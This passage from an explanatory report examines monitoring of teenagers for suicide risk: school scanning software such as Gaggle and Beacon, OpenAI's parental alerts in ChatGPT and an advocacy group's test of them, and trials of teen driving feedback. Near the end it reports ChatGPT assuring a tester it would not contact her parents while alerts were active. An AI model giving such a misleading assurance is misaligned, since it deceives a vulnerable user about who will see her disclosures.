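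Alerts are more likely to be correct for a teenager who has recently harmed herself or talked about suicide, because more such teenagers are in danger. The case for an app is therefore stronger in her family, especially if she knows about it and has agreed with her parents, and perhaps a therapist, on what they will do after an alert. If the 14-year-old in the example has shown no such signs, her parents should expect most warnings of imminent danger to be wrong and treat each one as a reason to ask her how she is.

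Burke and colleagues now have a federal grant to develop and test guidance for parents who receive these alerts, with MMGuardian as their partner. *Helping Parents Navigate Child Suicide Risk*, a summary by MRI, the foundation that funded the survey, says the next phase will examine whether parents respond more supportively and lock away dangerous items, and whether teenagers report fewer suicidal thoughts. That phase would be the first of these studies to ask the teenagers themselves. But if every family in it already uses MMGuardian, it will show whether the guidance helps, not whether teenagers are safer with the alerts than without them.

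## School software that scans students' accounts

Even if a teenager's parents decide against a monitoring app, her school may already be scanning what she writes at home. Since the pandemic, American schools have given nearly every student a laptop or tablet, and many pay a company to search these devices for signs of suicide, bullying or violence. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation that is suing for one district's monitoring records, cites an estimate that such systems cover nearly half of the country's schoolchildren.

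Companies that sell school monitoring software make bolder claims about safety than sellers of family apps. GoGuardian links its product Beacon to a 26% lower rate of youth suicide, and Gaggle claims to have saved 1,088 lives in one school year.

### Monitoring on a laptop at home

In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) studied the websites of 14 companies that sell this software to American schools. Twelve monitor students around the clock, wherever they are, and five monitor at least some activity on students' own computers.

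Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describe how Gaggle works in the schools of Vancouver, Washington. An algorithm scans what students search for and write on school devices, or on any device where they log into a school account. It sends a screenshot of anything worrying to the company's reviewers, and if they agree that it may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. Gaggle phones school officials when danger seems imminent, and if nobody answers it may ask the police to check on the student. (O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, but they relied on what the websites disclosed and appear to be wrong about this.)

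Parents may hear about an alert from the school. A Vancouver counsellor said that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, and six of the 14 companies offer a platform where parents can see their child's alerts. Parents have less say over whether the monitoring happens. In Neosho, Missouri, they agree to it when they sign the form for a school laptop, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. In Owasso, Oklahoma, a father with general privacy concerns asked whether his daughter could use her own laptop at school instead of the district's. The district refused, and he learned only after asking that it used Gaggle.

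### GoGuardian's 26%

The 26% figure comes from a 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compared 65 counties with "sustained" use of Beacon to 1,236 other counties, using suicide data from 2018 to 2022. Rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021–2022 the average rate in the Beacon counties was 26.4% lower.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. Suppose the rate in the Beacon counties fell from 10 to 8 deaths per 100,000 young people, while the rate in the other counties rose from 10 to 11. The estimated effect would be −2 − 1 = −3 deaths per 100,000, a 27% reduction from the rate of 11 that the Beacon counties would have reached if they had followed the others.

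The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one being permanently richer, and any national change that affects both equally, such as the launch of the 988 crisis line in July 2022. It cannot remove the effect of anything else that changed in only one group around the time the software arrived. The estimate is therefore correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Beacon.

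The pre-pandemic comparison is a weak test of that assumption because the data start in 2018, and about two years is too short to show whether the groups were already diverging. Schools then closed for different lengths of time in different places. Teenage suicides in the United States normally fall during the summer holidays, so long closures could have changed a county's rate regardless of the software. The researchers adjusted for demographic and regional differences, which may have accounted for some of this.

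Coverage is a bigger problem, because school districts buy Beacon but the study measured suicide across whole counties, which can contain many districts. A county's youth suicides may also include pupils at private schools and young people who have left school. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and did nothing for the rest, suicides among the covered half would have to fall by 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. If it covered a quarter, they would have to fall by 106%, which is impossible. The result is believable only if Beacon covered a large share of the young people in those counties.

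Youth suicide is also so rare that county rates can swing widely from year to year. At 10 deaths per 100,000, a county with 5,000 young people would average one death every two years. Its rate would be zero in a year with no deaths and 20 per 100,000 in a year with one. The overall difference was statistically significant, so chance is not the most obvious explanation, but its size could still depend on how much weight the researchers gave to small counties.

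The choice of counties could also explain part of the gap. Districts that keep a product for years may have steadier budgets or more counsellors than districts that drop it, and either could lower suicide rates. The two groups together include only 1,301 of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. A fairer test would include every county where schools started using Beacon, even if they later dropped it.

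Neither the abstract nor GoGuardian's announcement of the study (GoGuardian, 2025) gives the number of deaths, the share of students covered or the definition of sustained use. The announcement also doesn't name the researchers or their funder. Its footnote begins "We analyzed", which may mean that GoGuardian's staff did the work or may just repeat the abstract's wording. The researchers presumably needed GoGuardian's customer records to work out which counties used Beacon, so the company had some part in the study even if it did none of the analysis.

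The abstract states that "causal inferences are limited". In May 2025 GoGuardian acknowledged that the researchers had not drawn causal conclusions, but by September it was listing the same figure as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives" (GoGuardian, 2025).

In the September press release, GoGuardian also claims that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm". According to a footnote, this is the number of students at risk of harm whom Beacon flagged to schools between March 2020 and July 2024. The company therefore counted every one of them as a prevented injury, including any who were never in danger or whom nobody helped. It still displays the number at the top of its product page.

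### Gaggle's 1,088 lives

Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives more detail about what its software did in the 2024–2025 school year:

| Stage | Number | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 6.9 billion | |
| Items reviewed by people | 8.7 million | 1 in 790 |
| Incidents reported to districts | 482,203 | 1 in 18 |
| Emergency phone calls | 26,855 | 1 in 18 |
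| "Lives saved" | 1,088 | 1 in 25 |

The first three rows are believable and show how much the human reviewers filter out. About 17 of every 18 items the software sent them never became an incident, or slightly fewer if some incidents involved several items. Without the reviewers, districts might have received millions of alerts.

The last row is much harder to believe. Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle tracks about 6 million students. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the suicide rate for people aged 10 to 24 at 11 per 100,000 in 2021. At that rate, about 660 of 6 million young people would die by suicide each year. Gaggle claims to have saved about 1.6 times that many students, even though some students in its districts presumably died by suicide anyway.

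The comparison also favors Gaggle because the official rate includes people in their early twenties. The rate for children aged 10 to 14 is about 3 per 100,000, so the expected number of deaths among Gaggle's students is probably well below 660.

The 2024–2025 school year was typical. Gaggle claims to have saved 6,344 lives over five school years, an average of about 1,270 a year. Its students might be at higher risk than average, since districts may buy the software after a death. But for the claim to be true, their suicide rate without Gaggle would have had to be at least 18 per 100,000, even if the software prevented every death.

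Gaggle's report does not define a saved life. The company may count students who were planning or attempting suicide when staff reached them. Such help would be valuable, but among American high-school students, suicide attempts outnumber deaths by several hundred to one, so stopping 1,088 attempts would not normally save 1,088 lives. The total might also include students at risk from violence, but Gaggle does not break it down.

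### What districts' records show

Companies do not usually publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from public records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle flagged to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. Gaggle also flagged photography students' work as nudity and deleted it from their accounts, but the students' own copies showed that the flag was wrong.

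About a third of the Lawrence alerts were therefore useful, close to the share in the earlier example, where most alerts were false alarms because the danger was rare. Gaggle says trained staff review every concern before it reaches a district, so a person presumably approved these false alarms after the algorithm flagged them. The officials who judged the alerts could also have been wrong, since a struggling student may say she is fine.

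In Vancouver, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, or about 10% of enrolment. At one arts school the figure was about one in four, perhaps because its students write more fiction. A student there had to go to the principal's office over a mildly violent scene in a short story. The most extreme case in these reports is New Franklin, Missouri, a district with about 400 students, where the free school version of Bark has produced hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022. Even 200,000 alerts would be about 500 per student, and staff probably couldn't read them all.

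False alarms from school software can do more damage than a parent's mistaken question. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

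In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have prevented a suicide. But a lawyer quoted by Lurye said that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic, and the district's figures don't show how the 72 students fared afterwards.

Monitoring also creates security risks. When reporters asked the Vancouver school district for records about its software, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The files had no password, so anyone with the links could have read them. Gaggle has since begun requiring an account to open the links after 72 hours. It says they must stay open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly.

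In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district. *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* (The Lawrence Times) reports that a federal judge let claims about free speech and unreasonable searches continue but dismissed those of students who had already graduated. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) adds that the judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees because it had waited months to answer students' records requests. By then the district had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

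The Lawrence school district argues that it needs scanning software to comply with laws including the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). That act requires schools to filter the web. O'Daffer and colleagues treat scanning that links worrying words to a named student as separate from filtering and more invasive.

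### Outing and self-censorship

Judging by the Vancouver documents, Gaggle's alerts may have outed six or more students to school staff. These students had written that they were gay or transgender, or that they were struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had led a student's unsupportive family to learn that the student was LGBTQ+. Another Durham student wrote something private for an assignment after a teacher promised confidentiality, and was "blindsided" when Gaggle passed it to school officials. The teacher had not known about the software either. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, even though most staff had found it helpful.

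According to The Pitch, 18% of LGBTQ+ students in a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, said that monitoring software had outed them or somebody they knew. The figure is hard to use because dozens of classmates may know about one outed student. The survey also found that 55% of LGBTQ+ students, compared with 41% of others, had got into trouble over flagged activity or knew someone who had. These figures have the same weakness, but it applies to both groups, so the gap between them is somewhat more informative.

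*What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in 2023. Alerts should therefore out fewer students directly. But if a girl mentions her girlfriend in a message about wanting to die, the message would still trigger an alert, which could out her.

The evidence on self-censorship from these districts consists of individual accounts, which show how it happens but not how many students it affects. The Owasso father's daughter, Zoe Reiland, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. According to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, students at Lawrence High School ask each other "Will this get Gaggled?" before they send an email or hand in a presentation.

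It could also make the software less useful, because an algorithm can only detect what students write. The Vancouver counsellor, who thinks Gaggle is good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". This is easy for students with their own phones, but those who have only a school laptop must either write where the school can see or keep their thoughts to themselves.

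### The schools' reply

School staff who defend the software usually describe a student it helped. When Tracy Clements, a counsellor in Neosho, was offered an early version of such a tool, she said she had "real work to do". Within weeks, she received an alert that a student had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. Clements couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. She got the student help, and the experience changed her mind about the software. She also found that it identified students who hid their distress well, because "kids are more honest with Google".

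That story suggests that the software can help, and there are others like it. Lawrence officials say that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately wrote messages that Gaggle would pass to staff. The student knew about the monitoring and used it to ask for help, which would have been impossible with a hidden app.

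Some staff value the software despite its false alarms. The Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* quotes a staff member who received a Beacon alert because a student had searched "how to die". The student was in no danger, but the staff member still valued the program because other alerts had allowed the school to intervene. A counsellor in Vancouver said that a false alarm gives her a chance to meet a student she doesn't know.

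The research organisation RAND interviewed school staff and health-care providers for *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). According to K-12 Dive, the interviews turned up cases in which software identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would not have found. Interviewees also worried about data security, accuracy and the lack of oversight. Bryan and Lurye report that RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no research that had comprehensively examined the software's effect on suicide prevention.

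Those interviews support the claim that monitoring sometimes helps a particular student, but they don't show that it reduces suicide overall, which GoGuardian suggests by citing the Neosho school district. Neosho averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon in 2020, then had none for four years. The old rate would have meant eight suicides over those four years, so something probably changed.

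But GoGuardian also says that Neosho's rate had once been 30 times the national average. If two deaths a year was 30 times the average, a typical district of the same size would have about one death every 15 years. So if Neosho's rate had simply returned to normal, it would probably have had four years without a death even without the software. Clements had also started a community mental-health task force before the district adopted Beacon, and does not give the software full credit.

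Schools also need someone to respond to each alert. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, argues that more alerts won't prevent suicide in schools with too few counsellors. Vancouver's latest contract cost $328,036 for three years, about the cost of one extra counsellor. Nobody appears to have tested whether the software or the counsellor would keep Vancouver's students safer. RAND recommended that districts track what happens to students after an alert, but school officials told Bryan and Lurye that they don't measure how well the technology works.

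## Parental notifications from AI chatbots

A teenager may tell a chatbot about her distress directly because she wants an answer, whereas school software looks for distress in essays, emails and searches that students wrote for other reasons. The company that runs the chatbot already has her messages, so it can alert her parents without installing anything on her phone. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has sent such alerts since September 2025. In autumn 2026, outside testers reported that many of the alerts they expected never came, which OpenAI disputes.

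### How OpenAI's alerts work

To receive alerts, a parent must link their account to the teenager's. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either can end the link at any time, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so. The parents of the 14-year-old girl would therefore normally have to ask her before they could receive alerts, whereas parents who install a hidden app don't have to ask. Only one of the girl's parents could receive the alerts, because a teenager can link to just one parent or guardian.

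OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch announcement, describes the original process. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it flags. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI conceded that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought this better than staying silent. Human review probably reduces false alarms, as it does at Gaggle, but it takes time, and reviewers may read things the teenager has told nobody else.

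OpenAI has since extended its parental alerts to other dangers. In July 2026, it added cases in which it had closed a teenager's account over violent threats or acts (OpenAI, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). In August, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. In the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI also promised alerts about eating disorders.

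Parents learn very little from a ChatGPT alert. It names the type of concern and may list sources of support, but it includes nothing the teenager wrote, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a test report from the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, reproduces an alert that mentions only a prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". Bark's snippets and MMGuardian's full texts reveal much more. OpenAI's approach keeps a teenager's account of a break-up or a row with their mother private, but parents cannot tell a false alarm from a real one without talking to their child, which OpenAI advises them to do.

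Her conversations are less private from OpenAI, which can use them by default to improve its models, though her linked parent can switch this off. The institute also found that settings for personalised advertising were on by default in its new teenage accounts, although it saw no adverts there. It notes that a new California law will require such settings to be off for the state's teenagers, even if they unlink from their parents. That provision covers teenagers' data but not alerts.

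### Other chatbots

Meta already sends some parents alerts. In October 2026 it was also bringing parental supervision to the Meta AI app worldwide, letting parents monitor and restrict what their teenagers do there, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). "Monitor" could mean anything from seeing a list of topics to reading every message, and the difference would matter a great deal to a teenager. With OpenAI's link, parents cannot see a teenager's activity between alerts.

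Google's control is simpler. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how parents in 2025 could use Family Link to turn the Gemini chatbot on or off for a child aged 13 or over. The switch reveals nothing about the child's conversations, so it cannot alert anyone to a crisis.

Some specialist apps alert parents much faster than ChatGPT does. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. These apps presumably expect such disclosures and prepare for them. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom use it for other purposes, so matching that speed without many more false alarms would be harder.

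### Common Sense Media's test

When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed questions that Common Sense Media wanted answered, including how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. The institute's test partly answers both.

The testers created more than a dozen free accounts, registered each to a teenager and linked each to a parent's account before the first conversation. They played four characters: Amara, 14, who wanted to end her life; Priya, 13, who wanted to injure herself more severely; Vivian, 17, who was restricting her food before a competition; and Elise, 16, who was making herself vomit. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. None of the accounts produced an alert, although every conversation included explicit disclosures.

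The institute did receive four alerts in a longer series of tests on ChatGPT's replies about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts ChatGPT should answer with a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

| Test | Accounts | Prompts | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | More than 12 | Up to an hour of conversation each | Not reported | 0 |
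| Longer test before the August launch | 1 | 990 | 541 | 2 |
| Longer test after the launch | 1 | 450 | 251 | 2 |

Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other arrived three days after it. After the launch, the two alerts, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating, each arrived within an hour of testing on that subject, but neither gave the time of the conversation that triggered it. OpenAI sent no further alerts when later conversations on the same account returned to those subjects.

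### Why a prompt is not a crisis

Tech Times UK reported the post-launch figures under the headline *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT had missed 249 of 251 crises, or more than 99%.

But a suicidal teenager might send 25 prompts about wanting to die in one evening, and her parents would need only one alert. If the 251 serious prompts represented ten such evenings, OpenAI alerted the parent to two of the ten crises, but if they represented only two, it alerted the parent to both. The institute does not report how many separate episodes its prompts made up, so the share of episodes that OpenAI missed is unknown.

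The psychiatrists also judged a different question, whether the chatbot's reply should point the teenager to help. Their prompts covered conditions such as depression, psychosis and substance use, whereas OpenAI promises alerts only about self-harm, disordered eating and violence. The alerts about eating began only on 10 September 2026, so no prompt about eating in the pre-launch test could have triggered one. Many of the 541 prompts were therefore probably outside the system's scope.

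The new accounts are better evidence because each one represented one teenager in one crisis. If OpenAI had activated alerts on the 13 accounts, receiving none would be compatible with a system that catches about one such conversation in five, but not with one that catches most of them. However, OpenAI says it probably had not activated alerts on most of those accounts.

### OpenAI's reply and the testers' answer

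OpenAI says "the bulk of" the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). A representative quoted by Tech Times UK said that linking can take several hours because the company first checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

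OpenAI had told the institute that the wait was about three hours. The testers rechecked their accounts, found that some had been linked for longer than that, and stood by their findings. They did not report how many. Ten such accounts would be strong evidence of a failure, but with only three, even a system that catches half of all such conversations would send no alerts about one time in eight.

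Even if OpenAI is right about the wait, it does not excuse everything. The testers considered their accounts successfully linked, and a parent would presumably have thought the alerts were working. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page around the time it reviewed the institute's draft. The wait might explain why one alert took three hours before the launch, but not why another took three days. The second alert may have been about a later conversation, though, and a parent would have had the same trouble working out which conversation had triggered it.

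The institute offers a different explanation, that alerts depend on weeks of troubling history and not on how serious a conversation is. If so, a girl who had used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a plan to kill herself without triggering an alert. This would be a serious flaw, but the evidence is thin. The new accounts were free, while the accounts that produced alerts appear to have been paid, so history was not the only difference. The dates also fit this explanation poorly. The post-launch alert about self-harm came from a test on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began. The alert about eating came from a test on 11 September, the day after OpenAI introduced such alerts.

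The institute acknowledges several other limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the faster alerts in the second round may have been unrelated to ChatGPT for Teens. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, the testers did not try voice mode, and the institute did not calculate how closely its raters agreed. The teenagers were fictional, and OpenAI's reviewers could conceivably have recognised some of the conversations as tests.

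Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, ABC News reports. It still rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep minors off the chatbot. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

Nobody appears to have published a retest. Since the test, OpenAI has begun to introduce notices for parents when it suspends an account or ChatGPT ends a conversation over a serious concern about violence. These notices don't address missed alerts on self-harm. The institute also asked OpenAI to include the time of the conversation in each alert, but the time is not on the company's current list of what an alert may include.

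### Teenagers whom the alerts don't reach

A teenager who registers as an adult has no linked parent to alert. OpenAI tries to find such users by estimating their age from how they use ChatGPT. The institute's testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. Some prompts said the user was 13, and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teenage mode. OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that its estimate can take up to two weeks, so the test may have ended too soon, though that is a long delay for a 13-year-old in a crisis.

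Other teenagers use the teenage mode without linking their account to a parent's. Torney and Radesky asked how many families had linked accounts, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure. Torney and Radesky argue from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them.

If a teenager's account is not linked to a parent's, ChatGPT's reply is the only protection of this kind. The institute compared replies to 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. After the launch, 94% of the replies encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult, up from 87%, but 23% named a crisis hotline, down from 33%. OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed hotline information appearing more often for under-18s during the same period. Both findings could be true, because the institute's prompts were not a sample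 of teenagers' real messages.

### What parents don't see

An alert system can warn parents only about the dangers on its list. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) looked at what else teenagers use chatbots for. They compared 1,489 posts from two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 posts from six forums for parents, all about young people's use of AI for companionship or emotional support. A language model categorized the posts, and the researchers checked its categories against their own for 100 of them.

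| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can notice. A teenager who chats until 2 am looks tired the next day, and a sexual message stands out when a parent scrolls through the phone. A conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other, so parents may never learn that their child relies on a chatbot for comfort. Among the parents' posts, 37% described supervision, such as reading chat logs, and 39% described restrictions. Only 3% described using the chatbot together, and those posts involved young children.

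Relying on forum posts exaggerates some of these differences. Parents usually post because something has gone wrong, which would increase the share of posts about sexual content, and many were writing about younger children. With only 139 posts, the parents' percentages are also imprecise. But worry alone is unlikely to explain why parents overlooked emotional support, since many would also worry about a daughter who confides only in a chatbot.

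OpenAI's alerts would not fill this gap. They might warn the girl's parents about a risk of self-harm, but they would not show that she talks to ChatGPT every night because her friends have dropped her. Few teenagers would want software to report that. Each company's alerts also cover only its own chatbot. Among the teenagers' posts that named a product, 62% mentioned Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 28% mentioned ChatGPT.

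### What parents want to know

Parents often want to hear about more than what OpenAI reports to them. Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 and showed them 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Most of these looked fairly harmless. In one, a child asked about climbing on the roof to see the stars, and in another, a child asked for a harsh joke about a schoolmate.

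Twenty of the 24 parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. The child's question often worried parents more than the chatbot's answer, and 20 thought that a question might reveal harmful intentions. A system that alerted parents to every such question would send far more alerts than OpenAI's does, and most would probably be prompted by jokes or curiosity.

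The parents also wanted the chatbot to respond to many of these situations itself. Nineteen wanted it to correct the child's thinking, for example by explaining why the request was a problem. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support, and 16 wanted it to direct the child to parents or other help. The chatbot could do all of this without reporting the child.

These numbers come from a small group of parents whom the researchers had just shown a series of possible problems, which may have made them more anxious to monitor. Parents may also be poor judges of what deserves an alert. Berkane and colleagues cite a study in which parents treated a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time. Waiting for a pattern before sending an alert would be closer to the experts' approach, but it could miss a first disclosure.

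### When telling a parent is dangerous

Amara, the fictional 14-year-old in the institute's test, lives with an abusive father and warned ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counts the missing alert as a failure. It would be one for a suicidal girl with kind parents, but for a real girl in Amara's situation, alerting her father might be more dangerous than not alerting him.

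OpenAI lists no exception to its parental alerts for a teenager who says her parent is the danger. A reviewer might decide not to send the alert, but the company does not describe how its reviewers handle these cases. In 2025 OpenAI was working out when to contact emergency services, and gave the example of a threat to life when it could not reach a parent. That would not help a teenager whose violent parent can be reached.

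The short alert offers Amara some protection because it would not tell her father what she had said about him, but it would still give him a reason to question her or search her phone. She could refuse the link or end it, but ending it would send him a notice. Adults can name a "trusted contact" for OpenAI to notify about a serious risk of suicide, whereas a teenager can link only to a parent or guardian. An aunt or a school nurse might be a safer choice for Amara.

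Neither the institute's test nor the parent interviews can show how often an alert puts a teenager in danger, because Amara was fictional and Driscoll and colleagues did not speak to any children.

### When a teenager stops confiding

Far more teenagers have ordinary parents and would rather not involve them. A 14-year-old who knows that ChatGPT may alert her mother might stop mentioning self-harm, register a second account as an adult, or move to a chatbot that sends no alerts. Deterrence may help parents who want to prevent drinking, but here it works against them because it discourages teenagers from asking for help.

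Indirect evidence supports this worry. Berkane and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which teenagers expected a chatbot to keep secrets because it stood outside their social world, and a 2021 study in which young people valued a mental-health chatbot's anonymity. Alerts take away some of that secrecy and anonymity. But a girl who cannot bring herself to tell her mother might be relieved if the chatbot's maker did it for her, much as the student near Seattle used Gaggle to ask for help.

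ChatGPT's replies can make the problem worse. On one account with a linked parent and alerts turned on, it told a tester that it would not contact her parents. This may be technically correct, since OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert, but a 16-year-old would hardly notice the difference. If she confided in the chatbot because of that promise and her mother then received an email, she might reasonably feel that both had deceived her.

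Nobody has measured whether teenagers confide less once they know about the alerts, or whether they trust their parents less after one arrives. Driscoll and colleagues leave the first question to future research. OpenAI could partly answer these questions by checking its own records for how often teenagers unlink their accounts or stop using ChatGPT in the weeks after an alert. The records would not show whether teenagers who left had found someone else to talk to.

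## Randomised trials of reports to parents about driving, internet use and schoolwork

Researchers know a fair amount about how reports on hard braking, internet data use and missing homework affect families, but little about the effects of alerts about suicide or chatbot conversations. Randomised trials of driving, internet and homework reports all show that giving parents information can change what teenagers do, and they are more convincing evidence of this than surveys of grade or location tracking.

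Most of the trials predate current AI. Their software counted events or compared a number with a threshold, and didn't interpret what teenagers wrote, so the trials offer limited evidence about apps that scan messages. They are still relevant to how parents respond to reports, because a mother who learns that her son has been speeding has to decide what to say to him, however simple the software is.

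### Warnings to the driver and reports to the parents

In a trial published in 2013, Bruce Simons-Morton and colleagues compared warning only the driver with also informing the parents. According to *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review that Simons-Morton co-wrote, they used DriveCam, a device with cameras that save the seconds around any unusually sharp braking, acceleration or turn. It first recorded for a month without giving feedback, to provide a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the drivers to two groups. Both groups saw a light blink when they drove too sharply, but in one group the families also got weekly reports and access to the driving scores.

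When the light came into use, the rate of sharp manoeuvres fell immediately and significantly among the drivers whose parents got reports. The review concludes that a warning alone does not appear to change how new drivers behave. A later review, *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents*, also reports that the version involving parents worked better. All the drivers had the same camera and light, so the difference must have come from what the parents did with the reports, or from the teenagers knowing that their parents would get them.

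An earlier trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, had less clear results (Farmer, Kirley and McCartt, 2010, *Effects of in-vehicle monitoring on the driving behavior of teenagers*). The researchers fitted 85 teenagers' cars with a device that detected sudden braking or acceleration, speeding and unfastened seat belts. They randomly assigned the drivers to four groups, which differed in whether an alert sounded in the car and whether parents could see the records on a website.

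Canadian Underwriter's *More than monitoring needed to decrease risky teenager driving behaviour* (2009) reported that monitoring increased seat-belt use, but that speeding and sudden braking were harder to change. A more enthusiastic report on Cars.com, *Monitoring Devices Can Make Teens Safer Drivers* (2009), said that teenagers whose parents monitored them were 60% less likely than the control group to exceed the speed limit by more than 10 miles per hour. With only about 21 drivers in each group, two or three habitual speeders could change a group's average a lot, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

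Anne McCartt, one of the researchers, told ABC30 (*Teen Vehicle Monitoring Device*) that the device worked best when the teenager heard the alert and could correct the behaviour before the parent heard about it. This leaves the driver some control, since slowing down at the beep can prevent a report to the parents.

### A trial with teenagers who had traffic tickets

*In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent and largest of the three trials. The researchers recruited 240 pairs of one parent and one teenager aged 16 or 17 at six juvenile traffic courts in Ohio, after the teenager had received a ticket for an offence such as speeding. Every car got a monitoring device, but the researchers turned on its feedback in only two of the three groups. In those groups, the teenagers heard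 alerts when they braked or accelerated too hard or drove faster than 75 miles per hour, and received a report every two weeks.

| Group (80 pairs each) | What parents received | Risky events per 1,000 miles | Adjusted difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 101.3 | |
| Feedback to the teenager | Nothing | 106.3 | 2% lower (not significant) |
| Feedback to the teenager, plus parent training | The teenager's reports and training in how to discuss them | 77.7 | 32% lower |

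The margin of error on the 32% runs from about 10% to 49%, so the effect is probably real but could be modest. Feedback to the teenager alone cut the share of miles driven while speeding by 36%. Involving the parents as well cut it by 46%, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Warnings to the driver may therefore be enough to shorten a stretch of speeding, even if they don't prevent hard braking.

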